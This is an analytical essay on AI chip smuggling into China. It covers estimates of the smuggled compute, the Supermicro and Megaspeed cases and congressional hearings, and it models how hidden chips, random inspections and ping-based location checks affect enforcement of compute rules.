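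Since nobody knows the right value for any of these, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to see how the totals spread out. In one such draw, three-quarters of the Supermicro compute, half of the Megaspeed compute and all of the rest might have reached China. With an accuracy of 80% and a detection rate of 25%, the total would be

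(106,000 + 55,000 + 28,000) × 80% ÷ 25% ≈ 605,000 H100e.

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this first estimate, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### How much smuggling goes unnoticed

The detection rate is the biggest source of uncertainty in this calculation. Epoch AI's median is about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note puts the upper end at 60%. The simulation probably used 60%, because the note's median of 24.5% matches a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 10% to 60%, and lognormal distributions are a common choice for quantities like this.

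Simple division shows how much depends on this one number. If the roughly 300,000 H100e in public allegations were all real and had all reached China, the total would be

300,000 ÷ 80% = 375,000 H100e

at the highest detection rate and

300,000 ÷ 10% = 3,000,000 H100e

at the lowest. With 60% as the highest rate, the smaller total would be 500,000.

Epoch AI's range is lower than this because it discounts the allegations. Its medians imply that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged compute arrived (530,000 × 24.5%), which is less than half, though this is only a rough figure because medians don't multiply exactly. The discount does little to narrow the range. When Epoch AI uses only the diversion cases, the top of its range is still nine times the bottom, similar to the eightfold gap between 375,000 and 3 million. Its final range is narrower because it also uses the second estimate, from the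 Chinese market.

It is hard to tell whether Epoch AI's 25% detection rate is a good guess. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate for chips than for drugs, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals. By then, however, the chips from those deals are in China, so a detection rate of 25% doesn't mean that officials stop a quarter of smuggled chips.

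A single rate may also mislead, since large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. Suppose that authorities and reporters have noticed 60% of the compute in schemes as large as the top two, but only 10% of the rest. (Both rates are invented.) If all the allegations were true, they would imply

252,000 ÷ 60% + 28,000 ÷ 10% = 420,000 + 280,000 = 700,000 H100e.

Smaller schemes would then make up 40% of all smuggling but only 10% of the known cases. If BIS assigned its investigators in proportion to the known cases, it would assign far too few to smaller schemes.

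### Counting the dealers in China

Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores. How much they sell is much less clear. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order of 2,000.

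Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, and for 2025, when there was less reporting to go on, between 20 and 200. A vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a range so wide that the top is nearly sixty times the bottom. Some companies arrange their own smuggling and never use a dealer, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle only about 82% of smuggled chips. With 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, the total would be

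75 × 1,600 ÷ 82% ≈ 146,000 chips a year.

The simulation allows for much larger vendors from April to July 2025, when the H20 was under a new licence requirement. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million of them.

This second method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion cases. If one method produces 300,000 and the other 1.5 million, the average falls between them, so very high and very low totals become rare. Both methods also produce a few extremely high totals, which pull the averages up, so the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher of the two methods' medians.

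Averaging the two methods' estimates justifies a narrower range only to the extent that the methods make separate mistakes. Five of the twelve cases appear in both, and some of the servers on sale in China may be the ones that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted. If reporters have exaggerated the trade, both estimates will be too high, although no chip is counted twice, because Epoch AI doesn't add the two totals. If Epoch AI had instead picked one of the two methods at random for each draw, its range would have been roughly 200,000 to 2 million, which may better reflect the uncertainty.

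### Three estimates with a common ancestor

Epoch AI's estimate built on CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covered two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server makers, and re-export part of what they buy.

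The same researchers searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the researchers warned that the data were "patchy and likely unreliable."

ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 17,500–780,000 chips |
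| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000–1.6 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, resale only | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000–2.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million H100e |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about the number of vendors and their sales, so an error by CNAS could affect all three.

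Part of the remaining difference comes from converting chips to compute. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but according to Epoch AI, CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are much slower. Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more of the newer chips in both years. By its estimate, they brought in 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. That is an increase of two-thirds, but the compute tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, so a customs service that counted only chips would have missed most of the growth in compute.

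ChinaTalk also shows how easily a single disclosure can change such an estimate. It raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case broke. The 30% increase came from learning about more of the smuggling, rather than from growth in the smuggling itself.

### Customs records and seizures

Trade records offer one way to check these estimates without finding a smuggler. When Malaysia exports a server to China, both countries should record it. Juniewicz compared the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has much more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs.

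If the missing $3.2 billion bought compute at the same price as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to

3.2 ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e,

or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. It would be less if the importers declared black-market prices, which can be up to twice as high. Two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, for example when goods travel through a third port. The gap is therefore good evidence that something large went unrecorded, but weak evidence of how many chips it was.

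Officials in the countries along the route have often been unable to say more. In early 2025, Singapore was investigating servers that had gone to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. The minister K. Shanmugam said the question was whether they had then gone somewhere else, "which we do not know for certain at this point," according to Fortune (2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring 30 days' notice before exports of high-performance American AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025).

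A smuggler can avoid giving notice by declaring the goods as something else. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes 30 servers declared as electrical components. The $3.2 billion in the trade figures is about 260 times the value of that shipment.

Sometimes evidence of smuggling turns up at the destination. Gigabyte, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, said on November 30 that a server found in Shanghai containing banned chips had originally gone to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)). Gigabyte could identify where the server first went, but that was useful only after someone had found it.

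In *Covert Compute*, a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched public records for individual transactions. The records showed that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million in about six months, often as part of much larger contracts. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' price of about $30,000 per chip, the purchases and shipments together come to roughly 500 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median.

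Kondi says that these counts almost certainly understate the true volume, and they would be useless as an estimate of it. But they identify some of the buyers, which the simulations can't do. Most of the universities and institutes have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. If a government cares more about those users than about the total, knowing who bought 56 chips may be more useful to it than a better estimate of the other 660,000.

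BIS has few investigators to follow up such leads. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million.

### The Supermicro indictment

In the largest case in Epoch AI's table, the Justice Department has charged several Supermicro employees and arrested an executive of the company. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, called Company-1 in the indictment, and that brokers then moved most of the servers to China. Company-1 allegedly could not store or use that many servers.

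Prosecutors could demand evidence that journalists can't get, but the amount smuggled is still uncertain. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. At the average price in the case, those servers would amount to about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the 141,000 in the table. Other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of servers arrived, so Epoch AI uses half as its minimum.

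BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. It may know about other schemes that the press has not reported, in which case Epoch AI's detection rate is higher than the public record suggests. An agency can have good reasons to stay quiet while it builds a case, but meanwhile other sellers may not know which buyers to avoid.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

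According to Thairath Online, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed used to be a subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company. Five months after the first chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. That November, a Singapore company took it over, which made Megaspeed Singaporean on paper.

Megaspeed's ultimate ownership is still in dispute. Kondi describes a web of owners who may have ties to China. An Nvidia spokesperson reportedly said that Megaspeed was owned and run entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders (Crypto News Navigator). If its ultimate parent was Chinese, sellers needed a licence to supply it with the chips from October 2023 onward. Otherwise the sales were lawful, and so was renting the chips to Megaspeed's main customer, Alibaba.

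What Megaspeed could not lawfully do was send the chips to China. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The difference is

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips,

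or 37% of the imports. The case table counts all of these as allegedly diverted.

Other explanations are possible. Some of the chips may have been in storage, since the New York Times had found Nvidia products still in their boxes. The import figures combine Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, so a server that entered both countries might appear twice. But the racks that Indonesian officials found with chips missing suggest diversion. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion.

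Nobody could have found the gap from a single set of records. Customs officers knew what had entered their countries but had little reason to check whether it was still in a particular building. Nvidia could count the servers at the sites it visited. BIS had no licence applications to review. The public learned about the gap only because reporters compared the import records with Nvidia's count.

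Other information about Megaspeed had been available for months. McGuire cites a New York Times report that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed still received chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, because the list could stop Nvidia's own sales but not those of its distributors and server makers.

Outsiders raised concerns about Megaspeed four months later. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* described a Singapore office where reporters had found only two employees on a weekday. That month, Senator Cotton's office published a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and ties to American chip companies.

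More than a year later, in November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence for sales to companies like Megaspeed. That month, Malaysia and Singapore also stepped up their investigations, and a Chinese national faced charges related to 917 smuggled servers. Megaspeed announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

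The delay weakens the argument that BIS simply needed to see more. Better records would have exposed the gap of 50,000 chips sooner, but Nvidia did not need those records to stop selling to Megaspeed, nor did the senator need them to ask for an investigation. Still, without knowing where the chips had gone, BIS would have had trouble proving that Megaspeed had broken the law.

### The December hearings

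On December 1, 2026, House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than eleven hours as part of Congress's effort to find out who knew what about chip smuggling. Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), the defence is that Nvidia didn't know.

Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards, according to Mollman. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. Huang also said he could not be held accountable for which companies Nvidia's customers sold to.

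Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, notes that the hearing attracted attention partly because Jensen Huang had not disclosed a relationship with Alice Huang. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the committee that the main questions were how Nvidia had profited at the expense of national security and why the government had let it.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath on December 2, and the House released the transcript on December 7. Teter said that Nvidia had blocked sales to Megaspeed in 2025 and that he had told Huang "right away." Huang had said the day before that he learned of it only "quite a bit later" (Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026)). Teter's testimony supports the earlier reports that Nvidia had stopped its own sales. Whichever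 account of when Huang knew is correct, people at Nvidia had the information while other sellers were still supplying Megaspeed.

McGuire, who favours tighter controls, calls this a "massive compliance failure" and blames it on leaving enforcement to private companies. McGuire wants investigators to review Nvidia's sales with all its customers and determine how many chips went to each data centre. That would replace much of the guesswork in the simulations, at least for chips that passed through companies willing to share their records.

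It is also unclear what the government knew. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. If the letters show that the department warned Nvidia about Megaspeed early on, the shipments continued even though the department had the information. If the department gave no warning, Nvidia's lawyers may have known more about one of the region's biggest chip buyers than the agency responsible for enforcing the ban.

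## How enforcement weakens as less can be seen: the calculations

Even if Congress obtains every letter that the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia, some chips will remain invisible to BIS. A government's power to enforce a rule rarely falls in proportion to the share of compute it can't see. If it can see 97% of the world's compute, the unseen 3% can defeat one rule completely and make little difference to another. In good conditions, inspectors can police a million chips by checking fewer than a hundred.

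### A training limit and 660,000 unseen chips

Suppose several governments forbid training runs above a certain size. Smugglers had probably moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, or 3% of the world's compute. Imagine all these chips are in one place unknown to inspectors, and one developer uses them for a single run of 90 days, or 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds.

Two more assumptions concern speed. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is half the rate in earlier examples, because much training uses 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at half the speed of 8-bit ones. The chips achieve 40% of that maximum and lose the rest to breakdowns and waiting for data. The run then reaches

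660,000 × 10¹⁵ × 40% × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is about 200 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and four times the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, which produced Grok 4.

On the same assumptions, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Dividing a compute limit by this figure gives the number of unseen chips needed to break the limit in that time.

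| Limit on a training run | Unseen H100s needed | Share of the world's 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.0016% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 1.6% |

Governments would have to see 99.84% of the world's compute to make a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations impossible. If they raised the share they could see from 90% to 99%, they would find another 1.8 million chips, but the 200,000 still unseen could complete six such runs at once.

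*How to Catch a GPU* calls the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". It also gives a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to named companies. Researchers could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in the ordinary data centres of small companies, so the ceiling is likely far above the true figure.

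### Why dispersed chips do less

A single site with 660,000 H100s would need at least 660 megawatts, based on the figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s in *How to Catch a GPU*. It would also have been larger than any data centre known in December 2025. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month, and the hypothetical site could complete about 33. Scher and colleagues consider data centres above 100,000 H100e hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000.

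A violator would therefore have to spread the chips out. Sixty-six sites of 10,000 H100e would hold them all, and each could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations alone in about a month. Dispersal would not hinder the violator under a limit that low, because the sites would never have to work together.

A larger run would need several sites to train one model, which wastes compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models these losses. Internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, so each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the copies are averaged. The copies diverge between averagings, and averaging them loses some of the training progress. The loss generally grows with the number of sites. Small sites also have little memory, which can force the developer to train a smaller model than would be best for that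 amount of compute.

Rahman still concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing threshold with dispersed hardware, at a much higher cost. That is less certain for the largest runs, because the biggest published run of the kind Rahman models used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. But even if dispersal wasted nine-tenths of the compute, the 660,000 chips in the example would still perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

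Small sites are harder to recognise. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container. On the other hand, more sites give the violator more chances to be unlucky. If each has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% for ten sites, and 1 − 0.95⁶⁶ ≈ 97% for sixty-six.

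*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, argues that a combination of detection methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. This is plausible for an operation spread across many sites, but finding one site does not necessarily expose the rest. Rahman points out that a regulator might not even be able to prove that the site it found was part of a larger run.

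The 90 days matter too. Beyond a certain length a training run is not worth starting, because a developer who waited could finish sooner with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman puts this maximum at about four and a half months at today's pace of progress. Under a treaty that greatly slowed progress, it would be about 740 days. A violator prepared to wait that long would need only

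32,000 × 90 ÷ 740 ≈ 3,900 chips

for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A treaty that succeeds in slowing the field therefore makes a small hidden stock more useful, although informants also get more time to come forward.

### The same chips and a rule meant to slow a country down

For a government that only wants to stay ahead of another country, 3% of the world's compute is a modest loss, because the world's stock is growing 2.6-fold a year and adds that much in about eleven days.

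The chips matter more when compared with China's own stock, of which they are about a third. China has roughly 2 million H100e with them and would have 1.34 million without. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If China's stock grew at the same pace, smuggling would have put the country

9 × log₂(2 ÷ 1.34) ≈ 5.2 months

ahead of where it would otherwise be. Five months is worth having for a government that measures its lead in months, but the controls would still have kept most of their effect.

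Stopping only some of the smuggled chips would also have helped. If BIS had stopped half of them, the gain from smuggling would have been about 2.9 months, and if it had stopped nine-tenths, less than three weeks. Partially enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations does not bring the same benefit. If one violator controlled all 660,000 chips, officials could seize 600,000 of them and the violator could still finish a run above the limit with the rest.

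### When smuggling stops paying

Seizures may also discourage the next smuggler. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed analysing crime as a gamble, which people take if they expect it to pay better than the alternatives. Suppose that a smuggler buys chips for *C* and could sell them in China at a profit of *G*. If the authorities catch the shipment, they confiscate the chips and impose a fine of *F*. With a chance *p* of this happening, the smuggler can expect

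(1 − *p*)*G* − *p*(*C* + *F*),

which falls to zero when

*p* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *C* + *F*).

This assumes that the smuggler doesn't mind risk, has no other costs and can pay the fine. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so *G* is between half of *C* and all of it. At half of *C* and with no fine, smuggling stops paying once the chance of capture exceeds

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 33%.

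With a fine of twice *C*, the figure is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 2) ≈ 14%.

A fine of that size is realistic because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. If the chips sell for double their original price, the two thresholds rise to 50% and 25%.

Suppose a smuggler buys 1,000 chips for $30 million and would make a profit of $15 million by selling them. If the chance of capture is 25% and there is no fine, the smuggler expects to gain 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 30 = $3.75 million. A $60 million fine would turn that into an expected loss of $11.25 million.

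The same formula, solved for *G*, gives the lowest profit at which smuggling is worthwhile.

| Chance of capture | Lowest worthwhile profit, no fine | Lowest worthwhile profit, fine of twice *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% of *C* | 33% of *C* |
| 25% | 33% of *C* | 100% of *C* |
| 50% | 100% of *C* | 300% of *C* |

Enforcement works like a tax on smuggling, and the tax falls faster than visibility does. If officials catch a quarter of shipments instead of half, the profit smugglers need on each delivered shipment to cover the seized ones drops by two-thirds.

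Each smuggler quits when the risk reaches a certain level, but that level varies because some have cheaper suppliers or better customers. Smuggling therefore declines gradually as the risk increases, with the least profitable smugglers leaving first. Their departure makes chips scarcer in China and raises the resale price, which keeps some of the others in business.

### Why a detection rate is not a chance of punishment

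Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%, between the thresholds of 14% and 33%. If this were the chance of capture in Becker's model, a fine of twice the chips' value would end most smuggling at the lower resale price.

But the detection rate includes chips that only a journalist has noticed and chips that reached China before officials heard of them. A smuggler abroad may also never face an American court.

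Some invented rates show how much this matters. Suppose that somebody notices 25% of shipments, but officials seize the chips in only a fifth of these cases and collect a fine in a third of them. The smuggler then loses the chips 5% of the time and pays the fine 8.3% of the time. On the $30 million shipment, with a $60 million fine, the expected result is

0.95 × 15 − 0.05 × 30 − 0.083 × 60 ≈ $7.75 million.

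Smuggling is profitable again, even though the detection rate is still 25%. Removing the profit would take a fine of more than five times the chips' value, which a company set up for one delivery could not pay.

Someone moving a few hundred chips may also face a risk much smaller than the rate, since most of the known compute comes from two very large schemes. Repeated shipments complicate the comparison further. A smuggler with a 25% chance of discovery over ten shipments faces a risk of about 2.8% on each, if the risks are equal and independent. But investigators who find the smuggler may be able to impose fines for all ten.

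BIS could therefore deter more smuggling without detecting more of it, by acting faster on what it knows or by pursuing people who can pay. But a new source of information about chips already in China might raise the detection rate and deter hardly anyone.

### Finding a breach with 59 checks

Officials can find missing chips without checking every one. Suppose that a company declares a large stock of chips, of which a share *d* is missing, and an inspector asks to see *n* of them, chosen at random. A single check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − *d*, so the chance of discovering the breach is

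1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Nvidia could not find 37% of Megaspeed's imports. If that share is missing, ten checks give a 99% chance. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 59 checks work about as well for two million chips as for ten thousand.

Cutting the number of checks from 59 to 30 lowers the inspector's chance of finding a 5% gap only from 95% to 79%. Smaller gaps require more checks, and a 0.1% gap would require about 3,000 for a 95% chance of detection.

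Yonadav Shavit introduced this idea to compute governance in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, and the developer keeps records of how each training run proceeded. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of chips and their owners, read the stored fingerprints and ask the developer to show which run produced them. A developer who can't do so, or whose records reveal a forbidden run, has broken the rules. Inspectors also monitor the supply chain so that nobody can amass many chips outside the directory.

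The scheme relies on large training runs needing many chips. Suppose a country declares a million H100s and somebody uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. Those chips are 3.2% of the total, so inspectors need about 92 random checks to have a 95% chance of picking at least one. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period would use a tenth as many chips and require about ten times as many checks. A stricter limit therefore requires more checks, but sampling does not suddenly stop working below a particular run size.

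*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) works through an extreme case in which the world has 2.5 billion AI chips and a serious violation uses 10,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. Doubling the number of chips in the world would double the number of checks, because the violation would involve half as large a share of them.

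Checks can also miss what they are looking for. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) treats the inspection of satellites for nuclear warheads as drawing from an urn without putting anything back. If inspectors examine a small fraction *f* of the satellites, recognise a warhead with probability *κ*, and there are *D* warheads in orbit, the chance that they find nothing is about

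(1 − *κf*)ᴰ.

With *κ* at 90% and a tenth of the satellites inspected, inspectors would have a 9% chance of finding a single warhead and a 61% chance of finding at least one of ten. For chips, *D* is in the thousands. Checking one chip in 10,000 with the same reliability would give a 94% chance of detecting at least one of the 32,000 in the forbidden run. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large training runs than small, self-contained violations.

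### What defeats a random sample

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose freely from a complete list and that the operator can't change anything after they have chosen. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 chips at each of two sites but has sold half of them. If inspectors announce that they will visit one site on Monday and the other on Thursday, the operator can move the remaining 1,000 chips from the first site to the second between visits and pass every check. Baker recommends visits at short notice and at random times, with inspectors watching the exits. Operators might also have to keep chips for a minimum period, so that they couldn't explain a missing chip by claiming they had just shipped it.

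Inspectors must also be able to tell chips apart. If an operator can copy serial numbers, it can present the same chip 59 times with a different number each time. The formula would still give a 95% chance of discovery, but the true chance would be zero.

Chips often go missing together, which makes checks less informative than they look. Suppose a company keeps its chips in 100 equally large buildings and has emptied five of them. Sixty checks spread at random across all the chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If inspectors save travel time by visiting ten random buildings and checking six chips in each, the chance falls to 42%. Checking more than one chip in a building adds almost no information, because the building's chips are either all present or all gone.

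Several owners could also contribute to one forbidden run, and an inspector would recognise it only by comparing their records. This is one reason Shavit's scheme needs a directory that lists owners as well as chips.

The most serious problem is that violators may keep their chips off the list. If 3% of a country's chips are in an undeclared building and the rest comply with the rules, none of the chips that inspectors can sample are in violation, so even a million checks would find nothing. According to Baker, a nuclear inspection system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, international inspectors began investigating secret sites mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies.

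Violators will probably choose whichever method is hardest to detect. Baker and colleagues note an exception for those who combine several small breaches, who may face a higher or lower risk of discovery. Better checks at declared sites are still useful because they force violators to obtain chips secretly instead of misusing declared ones.

### Inspectors and violators who anticipate each other

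Game theorists have studied inspection games since the 1960s, at first for arms control. In these games, an inspector with limited resources decides where or when to look, the other side decides whether and where to break the rules, and each tries to anticipate the other.

Suppose that an inspector can visit one of two data centres each month. A breach that goes unnoticed is worth 40 to the operator at the large site and 10 at the small one, and the operator loses 20 if the inspector finds it. If the inspector always visits the large site, the operator cheats at the small one and gains 10. If the inspector visits both equally often, cheating at the large site is worth

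50% × 40 − 50% × 20 = 10

on average. But if the inspector visits the large site two-thirds of the time, in an unpredictable order, cheating is worth nothing on average at either site. Randomness thus does more than prevent bias in the sample. It denies the operator a safe place to cheat, provided that both sites are on the inspector's list.

Inspections cost money, which leads to a stranger result. Suppose that each visit costs $20,000 and always uncovers a breach, and that an undiscovered breach does $400,000 of harm. If the smuggler in Becker's model never cheated, the inspector would stop paying for visits, and cheating would become profitable again. The two sides are in balance when the inspector visits 33% of the time, so that smuggling just breaks even, and the smuggler cheats

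20,000 ÷ 400,000 = 5%

of the time, so that a visit is just worth its cost. A fine of twice the chips' value would reduce the visits to 14%, but the smuggler would still cheat 5% of the time. The harsher penalty saves the inspector money without improving compliance.

The inspector can escape this by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If an agency is legally bound to visit 35% of sites, chosen at random, smugglers can expect to lose by cheating and so have no reason to try. The agency must keep up the visits even if they rarely find anything, because cutting them whenever they find no breaches would encourage the next breach.

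*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the defender has an advantage in such contests. It borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. An attacker who doesn't mind exposure can try repeatedly, but a state or company that must appear innocent fails the first time somebody catches it. The argument is strong for a large cloud company that could lose its reputation and billions in future chip orders, but weak for the owner of a shell company, who can quickly register another one.

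### Which rules weaken gradually and which fail at a threshold

A rule weakens gradually if each unseen chip does about as much damage as the last. A chip tax weakens this way because an untaxed chip costs the government only the tax on that chip. A national cap does too. A country that may import 50,000 H100s and secretly brings in another 5,000 has 10% more than it should. The same is true of denying chips to a whole country, as long as the aim is to preserve a lead.

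A ban on training above a certain size fails at a threshold, when a violator has enough hidden chips to do what the ban was meant to prevent. An agreement to switch off all large data centres has the same weakness. Denying compute to a whole country also fails at a threshold if the aim is to keep a rival from building one particular weapon, because what matters then is whether the rival has enough chips to complete the design.

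When BIS licenses named users, enforcement can fail gradually or through a single mistake. Each front company that BIS approves by mistake gets only its own order, so small mistakes add up slowly. But if one order gives a weapons laboratory all the compute it needs, judging the other 99 applications correctly does little to keep the laboratory from getting it.

Both kinds of rule can also use the same threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months. Developers may legally pass it, but they must then notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. If one of fifty developers hides its run, the Commission still receives 49 notifications and learns most of what it wanted to know about the industry. But if a treaty banned runs of that size, one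 hidden run would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Thresholds also move over time. Ten thousand hidden H100s can perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, less than a third of 10²⁶. If developers need a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, as in the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, then in about 13 months the same 90-day run could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today. A government that relied on finding larger sites would then have to look for smaller ones or stop chips from reaching them.

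## What location checks and inspections would add

Searching for ever smaller data centres is slow, and officials could skip much of it if every exported chip regularly sent them evidence of its location. Congress is about to require something similar in the Chip Security Act. The leading technique is ping-based location verification, which needs little more than an accurate clock and a feature that current AI chips already have.

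### Timing a chip's answer

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place. It sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip combines the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back an answer that only this chip could produce. The server stops the timer and checks the answer. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and no signal is faster. The signal has to travel both ways, so if the whole exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

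10 × 300 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

from the server. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which would bring the limit down to about 1,000 km. But officials who want to be certain have to use the larger figure, because part of the connection may run over radio.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be across the strait in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least

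2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds

to answer. A 10-millisecond answer therefore proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor, since Jakarta and Bangkok are also within 1,500 km. A second server elsewhere would narrow this down, because the chip has to be within range of both. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes the result in the same negative way: officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

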